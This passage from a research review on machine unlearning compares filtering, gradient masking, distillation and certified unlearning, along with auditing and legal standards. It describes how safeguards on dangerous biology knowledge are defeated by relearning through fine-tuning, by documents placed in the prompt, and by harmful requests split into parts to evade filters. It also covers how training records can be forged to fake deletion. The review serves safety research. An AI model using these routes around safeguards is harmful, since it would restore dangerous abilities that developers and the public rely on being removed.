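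The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of relearning on about 300 million tokens, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. That is over ten times as much relearning as the methods O'Brien and colleagues applied after training could withstand. It is also 20 times as many steps as Lee and colleagues used in their main tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. However, Rosati and colleagues found that the filtered models' advantage can disappear under a different test.

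Filtering individual tokens from training data can remove more of an ability than filtering whole documents, while harming other abilities less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

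Those figures describe the models before relearning. Training the token-filtered model to match the unfiltered one took 13 times as many tokens as training an RMU model to do so. The document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, so filtering doesn't always have a large advantage.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the unwanted documents in the training data but confine what the model learns from them. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some of the network's units for the forget set. Documents labeled as part of that set can update only those units, and the developer sets the units' weights to zero after training. Unlabeled documents on the same subject tend to update the same units, so the method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. The method took about 6% more compute to reach the same general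 performance.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with unlearning during the original training. It removes the documents with the most medical content, which make up 20% of the tokens, and trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which adds about 2% to the number of steps. A commenter on the post by Lee's team had suggested using unlearning techniques during pre-training, although another commenter recalled that this could harm general abilities. The harm was small in DETER's largest model.

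The next table shows how many tokens of relearning each model needed before it predicted the target text as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85 million to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
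| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | not tested |
| DETER | not tested | 2.09 million |

RMU appears to beat document filtering in the last column because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. DETER took about 20 times as much relearning as filtering alone. The filter left some medical text in the corpus, so the filtered model only approximated one retrained without any. Still, the result suggests that a developer can make content harder for a model to learn than it would be if the model had simply seen less of it.

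The absolute numbers in that column are tiny. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the original training. The numbers are probably this low partly because recovery was measured on PubMed, a collection of medical research articles, while the unfiltered model had learned mainly from educational web pages. A little training on PubMed teaches a model how such articles are written, so it can catch up with the unfiltered model before it has learned much medicine. In the biology test, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles used to measure recovery, which made catching up harder. Results on medical exam questions also suggest that the low numbers exaggerate how much medical knowledge had returned. At the end of longer relearning runs, DETER models still did worse on these questions than document-filtered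 models, though no worse than token-filtered ones.

All these methods add only a few percent to the compute needed for training, but a developer who discovers a problem afterward would have to repeat the whole training run. UNDO is designed for models that are already trained, though its strongest setting uses nearly as much compute as retraining.

### Whether rebuilding still counts as unlearning

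When a student starts from random weights, none of the original model's weights survive and training takes about as long as retraining. By those standards, unlearning followed by distillation is retraining on a teacher's outputs. One commenter on the team's post argued that it is much like filtering out harmful text. An RMU model produces noise on harmful text and otherwise behaves normally, so it acts as a built-in classifier, and a separate classifier might do the same job more efficiently. A team member replied that the teacher's predictions can reveal unwanted content even on harmless text, as in the data center example, so skipping harmful documents during distillation would not be equivalent.

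The student is not a retrained model in the strict sense, because its teacher started from a model that had learned from the forget set, and this may affect the teacher's predictions on every other subject. Someone who wants her records to have no influence on a model could reasonably reject a student whose teacher had trained on them. Any proof that the student is close to a retrained model would have to account for the teacher's influence. This indirect influence matters less if the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, and relearning parity is a suitable standard in that case.

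With a lower α, UNDO is closer to ordinary unlearning because part of every old weight remains. No single value of α separates unlearning from retraining, and comparing what each procedure saves is more useful to a developer. Distillation lets the developer test and correct the unlearned teacher before starting the compute-intensive stage, whereas the effects of a filter become fully clear only after training. It also adds little compute for a company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, as many do, but it protects only the smaller model. Lee and colleagues used students the same size as their teachers, so they didn't test this case directly.

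Bruce Lee, who co-wrote the paper, draws a stronger conclusion in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). He suspects that no method applied after training can make unlearning robust with little compute, because a network's abilities share the same weights and removing one means rebuilding much of what supports the others. He thinks robust unlearning requires heavily damaging the model, but that this does not guarantee success.

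The matching experiment supports part of this argument, since it shows that even nearly perfect imitation of a retrained model fails when training starts from the original weights. But it tested only training on outputs, and UNDO damages all the weights regardless of what they do. The commenter who compared distillation with filtering guessed that noise aimed at the right weights could give near-perfect robustness for 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Members of the team agreed that targeted noise was promising but had not shown that it worked.

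## What a formal guarantee would have to show

Researchers have judged all these methods by trying to bring the content back, but a failed attempt does not rule out that another would succeed. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) measured how the result depends on effort by searching for prompts that would make three unlearned versions of SD-Turbo, an image generator, produce sexual content. With a budget of 100 queries, the success rate was zero for all three. With 10,000, it was 8% for the version unlearned with ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE, and the rates had not leveled off.

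A proof could cover recovery attempts that nobody has made yet. The main candidate is certified unlearning, which comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a model retrained without the removed data. Such proofs exist mostly for small networks, and they offer no protection once someone has a copy of the original weights.

### Closeness to a retrained model

Because training involves randomness, certified unlearning compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce the same results. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give the usual definition. It borrows from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. For every set *O* of possible weights:

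Pr[unlearned model in *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in *O*] + δ

Pr[reference model in *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in *O*] + δ

The reference model has never had access to the forget set. ε limits the ratio between the probability of a result under unlearning and its probability when training the reference model, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the two procedures produce every result with the same probability, and the unlearning is exact.

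The guarantee also covers whatever someone later does with the unlearned model. Suppose a person fine-tunes it with some fixed procedure. For any given random choices in that procedure, some starting weights lead to the return of the content and others don't. Let *O* be the set of weights that do. The definition limits the probability that the unlearned model is in *O*, and averaging over the random choices gives:

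Pr[content returns from unlearned model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[content returns from reference model] + δ

The same reasoning, which researchers call post-processing, applies to prompting, pruning and quantizing. It also applies to fine-tuning on the forget set, although the reference model would then learn the content too, so the limit would be high. The result resembles relearning parity, except that it holds for every procedure at once.

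The strength of this guarantee depends on ε. If the reference model regains the content with probability 0.02, then ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 limit the unlearned model's probability to 1.65 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 0.043. With ε = 5, the formula gives 2.98, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying the reverse inequality to the probability that the content stays gone lowers the limit only to 0.993. The guarantee is also weaker when the reference model is more likely to regain the content. If that probability is 0.5, even ε = 1 allows the unlearned model a probability of about 0.82.

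The reference is often something other than an ordinary retrained model. Dolgova and Stich use a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. The guarantee still holds if the procedure ruins both models equally, so a certificate needs a separate condition that the model remains useful, as relearning parity does. The proof also doesn't directly compare the unlearned model with an ordinary retrained one.

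### Retraining only the affected parts

A developer who plans for deletions can get exact unlearning without retraining everything. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, introduced a method for this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). SISA divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on each answer. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model's weights before each new slice. To delete an example, the developer restores the one model that used it to the copy saved before its slice, then retrains from there without the example.

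Sharding saves less time as requests accumulate. If 20 requests fall at random on 20 shards, they affect about 13 shards on average, and 60 requests affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards.

"Machine Unlearning" tested training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deleting 8 examples from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and deleting 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, deleting 39 examples was 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from pre-trained weights reduced that drop to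 about two points, but those weights must also be free of the deleted data.

SISA is also a poor fit for generative models, because voting works for choosing a label but not for writing an essay. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) adapts SISA to generate synthetic records by pooling samples from every model. A developer could instead average the models' next-token probabilities, but each model would have learned from only a fraction of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them for each answer.

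### Proofs for models that are already trained

Most unlearning methods have no certificate. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' survey *SoK* (2026), 98 papers present approximate methods without a certificate, 14 give certificates that require a convex loss, and 11 give certificates for non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have.

Convexity helps because a convex loss has no separate valleys where the original and retrained models could end up. A developer can use the curvature of the loss to estimate where retraining would end, move the weights there in one step, and add noise to hide the remaining error. The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so the matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10^18 entries.

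*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both the matrix and the convexity assumption, though it still assumes a smooth loss. The method estimates how each training example changed the final weights and stores the correction that would undo it. Deleting an example then means adding its correction to the weights, which takes milliseconds. But each correction contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ResNet-18's 11 million weights, the corrections would take about 2.2 terabytes.

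Another option is to train with differential privacy from the start, so that no single record has much influence on the model. Shankar and colleagues describe DP2Unlearning, which uses this approach to give language models a formal guarantee, but the noise it requires makes the models less useful. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger forget sets, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for a hundred, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, depending on whether those records were included in training.

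Noise is expensive in any large model. The simplest certified method shortens the list of weights to a maximum length *C*₀ and then adds noise once. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give the standard deviation of the noise on each weight as:

σ = *C*₀ · √(8 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 · *C*₀. *C*₀ is the length of the whole list, which is √*d* times a typical weight in a network with *d* weights of similar size. The noise is therefore about 1,400 times as large as a typical weight in a network with 20,000 weights, and about 800,000 times as large in one with 7 billion.

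Koloskova and colleagues reduce the noise by spreading it over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · (clip(*g*) + λ · θₜ) + noise

Here γ is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient on the retain set, and λ sets the weight decay. Clipping shortens the gradient if it exceeds a maximum length. The procedure works because, when it is run from both the original and the retrained model, weight decay pulls the two models together, clipping limits how far the gradients can push them apart, and the noise hides the remaining gap. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the loss, which is an advance for neural networks.

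Koloskova and colleagues ran small experiments in which they unlearned a random tenth of the training data from networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, using ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 passes. In a third test, they trained and unlearned only the last layers of a ResNet-18 and left the other layers, which had been trained on public data, unchanged. This network reached 85% accuracy about 10% sooner than with retraining.

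Little of the original network may have survived. In one run, weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 noisy steps, leaving about a billionth of their original values. Each clipped gradient could move the weights by at most 0.1, while the noise moved them by about 35. Accuracy collapsed, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that useful information had survived. Given these numbers, unlearning seems instead to have produced a nearly random network that happened to be a good starting point for fine-tuning.

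Dolgova and Stich give a general argument that supports the same conclusion. This kind of certificate has to hold for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. If unlearning yields a bad model 1% of the time and ε is 1, the same noisy steps, started from random weights, can yield a bad model at most about 3% of the time. Those steps would therefore train a good model from scratch, so unlearning can't take fewer steps than the fastest way of retraining. The argument covers only methods whose number of steps doesn't depend on the starting weights.

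Ordinary noisy fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps without noise did not restore it. Dolgova and Stich changed the method to add noise to one block of weights at a time, and they replaced the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. After unlearning a CIFAR-10 class, one of their classifiers scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% after retraining. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

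The estimate is the weak point because it comes from only ten pairs of training runs, too few for a guarantee this strict. If one pair in ten exceeded the estimated distance, a sample of ten would include no such pair about 35% of the time, while δ is supposed to be 0.00001. The 0.85 minutes also can't include these training runs, although one estimate can serve many similar requests. Dolgova and Stich present the certificate as conditional on the estimate, and they can recalculate ε for a finished run if the estimate turns out to be too low.

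### Guarantees about outputs and nearby weights

Other proofs guarantee less. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) uses simple statistical models of the data to estimate how a deletion should change a classifier's outputs. If those models are good enough, the unlearned classifier's outputs are, on average, no farther from the ideal retrained model's than the original's were. A developer can check only part of that condition, and an average doesn't protect each individual. A limit on outputs also applies only to what people do with the outputs, not to further training of the model. Lee and colleagues' two students had almost the same outputs, but one relearned much faster than the other.

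Mansi and colleagues instead certify an upper limit on the probability that an image generator produces an erased concept. They sample many variations of the concept's text representation, use classifiers to count how often the concept appears in the resulting images, and add a margin for sampling and classifier error. The limits were on average 16.2% higher than the success rates of standard attacks. The certificate is more informative than a list of failed prompts, but it covers only the chosen variations and the current weights, so it no longer applies after fine-tuning.

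Zhang, Xia and colleagues come closer to a proof about relearning. They put an upper limit on the score a model can reach after someone shifts its weights by at most η and adds random noise. Their recovery experiments used distances of only 0.4 and 0.8, while Weight Distortion's noise moved ResNet-18 by about 66. A longer fine-tuning run could easily move the weights farther than η, where the limit no longer applies.

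They also extend the limit from one reference model to certified unlearned models. It holds for such a model with a probability of at least:

e^(−ε) · (Pr[a retrained model is within η of the reference] − δ)

If half of all retrained models were that close and ε were 1, this would be about 18%. Separate training runs usually end much farther apart, so the true value may be zero. The proof also allots the whole distance η to the gap between the two models, leaving none for later fine-tuning of the unlearned model.

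### Showing that unlearning took place

Even with a sound proof that an unlearning procedure works, an outsider still needs evidence that the company carried it out. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weights can't provide this evidence. Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Without changing any weights, a company could take the record of its original training, replace every batch that contains a deleted example with one that doesn't, and present the result as the record of a retrained model.

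Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined as a property of procedures, and that companies must open those procedures to audit. Their argument shows that a model hasn't necessarily unlearned data just because a retrained model could have had the same weights. They present this as a refutation of approximate unlearning, but it doesn't refute certified unlearning, whose definition compares the probabilities of all possible results. An auditor would still have to check that the company ran the certified procedure and drew the noise at random.

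Forging a training record may be harder than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between honest runs, so an auditor could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that suitable replacement data are rare. If a forged step may differ from the real one by at most τ, the share of possible data that works is at most roughly τ^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *d* is the number of values in the data and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. With τ = 0.01 and *d* − *r* = 100, that is 10^−100. A random search would almost certainly fail, but a company could search more cleverly, and neither result rules out better attacks.

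A company can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this method to unlearning and adds defenses against two known forging attacks. If the method works as intended, it can establish that the company produced a properly unlearned model, but not that the company deleted the old one.

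Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose simpler evidence for language models. The company runs both the original and the unlearned model on an answer and calculates:

gap = average over tokens of (log *p*(original) − log *p*(unlearned))

Here *p* is the probability each model gives to a token. The gap should be large for the deleted data and close to zero for the rest. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods for this gap, forgetting, preserved abilities, and whether an outsider could tell from the model's answers what the company had deleted. No method passed all four tests.

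The proposed remedy first trains the unlearned model to have a large gap on the forget set. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap and tries again without that draft's words. This improved most scores, but it is an output filter, and the model trained on the deleted data still answers the questions. The gap measures only how much less probable an answer has become, so gradient ascent or any other method that suppresses the content can also produce a large gap.

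### Surviving copies of the original weights

The post-processing argument fails for anyone who also holds the original weights, because it assumes that the later procedure can access the original model only through the unlearned one. A person with both models can use the original, which recovers the content with probability 1 whatever ε is. Comparing the two models can also reveal which examples the company deleted, as in the attacks that WARP is meant to resist.

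A claim of removal has to cover every copy of the model. Thudi and colleagues describe exact unlearning as discarding the old model before training a new one. With SISA, the developer also has to destroy every saved copy trained on the slice containing the deleted example. Backups, fine-tuned versions of the original and models distilled from it can carry the content too. A company can try to find all of these on its own servers, but a certificate for a new version of an open-weight model gives no protection against people who kept the old one.

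### The legal standard

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Its test takes into account the means reasonably likely to be used to extract personal data from the model. European law does not require an ε.

The Board's test is weaker than certified unlearning because it covers only realistic procedures, while a certificate covers every later procedure, however resource-intensive or unlikely. But the test is stronger in another way, because a certificate limits only what the forget set adds. If the retain set contains other documents about the same person, even a perfectly retrained model may reveal her data, and she could reasonably object.

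A realistic relearning test seems closer to the legal question than a proof does. If a model runs on a company's servers, someone trying to recover the unlearned information would probably use prompts and perhaps a paid fine-tuning service. If the model is published, they might also fine-tune it on harmless text or a few related documents.

Passing such a test would not settle whether the company has met its duty to erase data under Article 17. Kolpakov notes in *The AI right to unlearn* that there is still no consensus on what counts as successfully erasing data from a model. A company could use a certificate to show that the deleted records have little influence on the new weights, but a regulator would also need evidence about what people can extract from the model and what happened to the old copies.

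## How content returns to a model that never trained on it

A model retrained without the content a developer wanted removed can still produce it. The model may assemble it from other things it learned, deduce it from facts that remain, or take it from the user's prompt. The removal has still succeeded in the strict sense, but that is little help if the goal is for the content never to appear.

### Generalization

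Bogen and colleagues consider a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and retrains the model. The new model would still have learned from pictures of spiders, other superheroes, and people in red and blue clothes. It could combine these elements into a picture that a court might find substantially similar to the character.

The developer could delete more, but there is no obvious place to stop. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween show the costume, even though they are not copies of the comics. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the generator. For a concept like this, what counts as a retrained model depends on which data the developer chooses to delete.

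Besides the Spiderman thought experiment, Bogen and colleagues give a real example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which he appears, such as those people take at Disney World. The model draws a recognizable Mickey when asked. This shows that deleting one category of picture may not be enough to remove a character. It is weaker evidence that a model can build a character from parts alone.

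Private information can return in a similar way. Suppose a developer removes all of a woman's records, and a user then types in her address and demographic details and asks about her health. The model may infer an answer from what it learned about similar people. Even if the answer is wrong, it can violate her privacy, as Bogen and colleagues point out. To prevent the inference, the developer would have to delete other people's data, which they may have been happy to provide.

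In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how often deleted text returns. They trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it wrote the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages exactly. The researchers deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

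A new model trained on data with only exact copies of a set of passages deleted still completed about 40% of them. Deleting all text that shared any run of five tokens with a passage reduced this to about 1%, but also discarded nearly a third of the training data.

Most of the 40% reflects incomplete deletion. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. Many came from web pages built on a template. One genealogy site uses the same questions on its pages about the McSweeney and Ragsdale families, so a model can learn one page from the other. The few passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no passage that a model had recreated through more complex generalization, although their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters and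 larger ones may generalize better.

### Deduction

A removed fact may also follow from facts that the developer kept. In an example adapted from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a model knows four facts about an invented family:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

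The developer wants to remove fact 1, but deleting it alone achieves little because facts 2 and 3 together imply it. Deleting fact 3 as well doesn't help, because fact 4 implies fact 3. The developer has to delete either facts 1 and 2 or facts 1, 3 and 4, so the model also loses Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father, which nobody asked it to forget.

In a real family, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the deduction would be only probable. Wu and colleagues treat such rules as certain. They call a fact "deeply" unlearned if, under the rules, it no longer follows from the facts left in the model. This standard is stricter than retraining, since a model retrained without fact 1 would still contain the other three, from which fact 1 follows.

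Their test, published in October 2024, used 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They taught these facts to four language models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. If *S* is a minimal set of deletions, meaning one that blocks every derivation and contains no unnecessary deletion, the two scores are:

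recall = largest share of any *S* that the method removed

accuracy = share of the facts outside that *S* that the model kept

No method reached 80% on both recall and retention of other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, retaining 77% of the facts it was supposed to keep at a recall of at least 80%. It could remove the target fact alone with little damage, but that fact could still be deduced from the facts that remained.

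Even a recall of 80% may leave the fact derivable. In the family example, a method that deleted facts 1 and 3 would score 67% on recall and 100% on accuracy, although fact 1 would still follow from facts 2 and 4. However, none of the four methods trained on a retain set, and doing so might have reduced the damage. The models had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts more easily than knowledge from pre-training.

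A newer benchmark, from August 2026, tests whether a model can still use a removed fact as a step in its reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions with six logical structures. After unlearning that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, for example, a model might have to say on which continent he held citizenship, with no mention of France in the question. The main set has 3,000 questions, 500 for each structure, built from facts about the real world. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and calculated:

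forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

The table gives this score, as a percentage, for three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

| Type of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 |
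| Chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 |
| Another name for the same thing | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 |
| Property that two things share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 |
| Elimination of alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 |

A developer who tested the task vector method only with direct questions and chains would think that it had removed about 60% of the knowledge, but the figure is near 30% when measured with other questions. Testing several question structures is clearly worthwhile, though some questions may be answerable without the removed fact. One sample question states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person does not, then asks what follows. A model that had never encountered Harry Potter could answer correctly. Qian and colleagues did not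 test a model retrained without the removed material, so their results don't show how much of the apparent leakage comes from ordinary logic.

They also tried to recover the answers by sampling five responses, quantizing the model to 4 bits, or repeating key words in the question. In 40 of the 54 comparisons, they recovered a larger share of the answers to multi-step questions than to direct ones. Guessing may explain part of this, since there are far fewer continents than countries to choose from.

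No method combined good forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved reasoning. A method called PALU flattens the model's leading predictions at the start of sensitive answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it allowed at most 12.9% of the answers to return, but it also halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU preserved 99.2% of the original score, but up to 76.3% of the answers came back.

These results are less direct evidence about deduction than those of Wu and colleagues. A model that had really lost Louis Joseph's citizenship would have to guess his continent or work it out from other facts, so most of the leakage in the newer benchmark is probably knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. The family example would remain a problem even if removal were perfect.

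### Information in the prompt

Language models can learn from text in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue that this undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. The title is their term for bringing removed knowledge back through the prompt.

They illustrate it with animals. A model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes the tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for the zebra, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. If *M* is the original model and *M*′ the unlearned one, the claim is:

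*M*(question) ≈ *M*′(definition + question)

A prompt can describe a tiger to a model that never encountered one in training, so a better unlearning method could not prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues apply the argument to dangerous or forbidden abilities and exclude privacy. They ran no experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models they had trained without documents about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

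A model can help a user who already has a technical document but doesn't understand it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow it until a model explains the difficult parts, using general chemistry that the developer wanted the model to keep. The model adds less when the user needs only the information itself, because a user who can supply the information already has it. For example, someone who types a phone number into the prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it. O'Brien and colleagues make a version of this point about models with search tools, since a person could search for the same documents directly.

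### What removal can achieve

Removal works best on content that nothing else in the training data would lead a model to produce. At the other extreme are examples that a retrained model gets right anyway, like the correctly labeled cat photos. The main kinds of content fall between these extremes roughly as follows:

| Content | Effect of complete removal | What can still produce it |
|---|---|---|
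| Arbitrary private fact, such as a phone number | The model can only guess | A prompt or search tool that supplies it |
| Memorized passage | Mostly gone, if near-copies go too | Predictable wording |
| Fact connected to others, such as a family relationship | Gone only if the supporting facts go too | Deduction |
| Specialized technical knowledge | Much reduced | Documents in the prompt, or derivation from general science |
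| Composite image, such as Spiderman | Less likely to appear | A combination of familiar parts |
| Artistic style or general skill | Small, unless the developer deletes much of the data | Other examples that teach the same thing |

Bogen and colleagues note that even a deleted phone number could reappear, since a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can generate new ones. But there are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a model is unlikely to produce the right one by chance, and if it did, it still wouldn't link the number to its owner. An arbitrary fact is therefore close to the ideal case for removal, unlike a private fact that correlates with public ones, such as a person's health.

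For technical knowledge, the best evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who made models resist relearning by filtering their training data. They suspect that filtering works because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. General tendencies seem to be different, since models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones when O'Brien and colleagues tested them. This may be because a model doesn't need any particular document to produce an insult or comply with a harmful request. That explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern in the table.

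### The case for partial protection

A safeguard that someone can defeat may still be worth having if defeating it is hard enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of relearning is not much in absolute terms. The runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a few dollars per processor-hour. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more.

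Good training data are a greater obstacle. The relearning runs used 24,453 biology documents from the WMDP team, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting suitable data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. However, nobody knows how well a cheaper, worse dataset would work.

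Once a model's weights are published, only one person has to do the work of restoring the knowledge, because that person can post the new weights for everyone else to download. Partial protection should therefore work better against many people acting separately, with little money or skill, than against an organized group that shares its results. It is also a poor reason to publish a model that the developer would otherwise have kept private, because the added exposure could outweigh the protection.

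An imperfect safeguard may be enough to satisfy the law. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove data and suppress related outputs. Under that standard, a developer would not necessarily face a large fine if its model occasionally produced something close to the deleted content.

### What output filters add

On a hosted service, the provider can filter both prompts and outputs. An output filter works regardless of how the content arose, so it can block a picture of Spiderman whether the model memorized the character, assembled him from parts or followed a detailed description. The provider can also update the filter when a new problem appears, without retraining the model.

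A provider that controls the service can even make in-context learning useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and put it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. A vaccine researcher could then get help that an anonymous user could not.

Filters can block legitimate parodies of Spiderman and miss harmful requests that a user has split into innocent-looking parts. Shumailov and colleagues add that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

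Filters that look for matching text can also fail on services that let customers fine-tune a model. Liu and colleagues altered copies of recent texts, including a news article and a blog post, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on these copies, many of the models could reproduce the original almost exactly. A provider that screened customers' training data only for exact passages would miss the altered copies, although a filter on the model's outputs could still catch the reproduced text.

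Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without these protections. Bogen and colleagues say that companies building products on an open-weight model would need to install their own filters. Those filters protect the companies' customers from unwanted content, but they don't stop someone who has the weights and wants that content.

A developer can build some resistance to in-context learning into the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers to their filtered models, the models no longer answered the biology questions well, even with the abstract in the prompt. But none of the safeguards worked once the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology documents and then supplied the abstracts.
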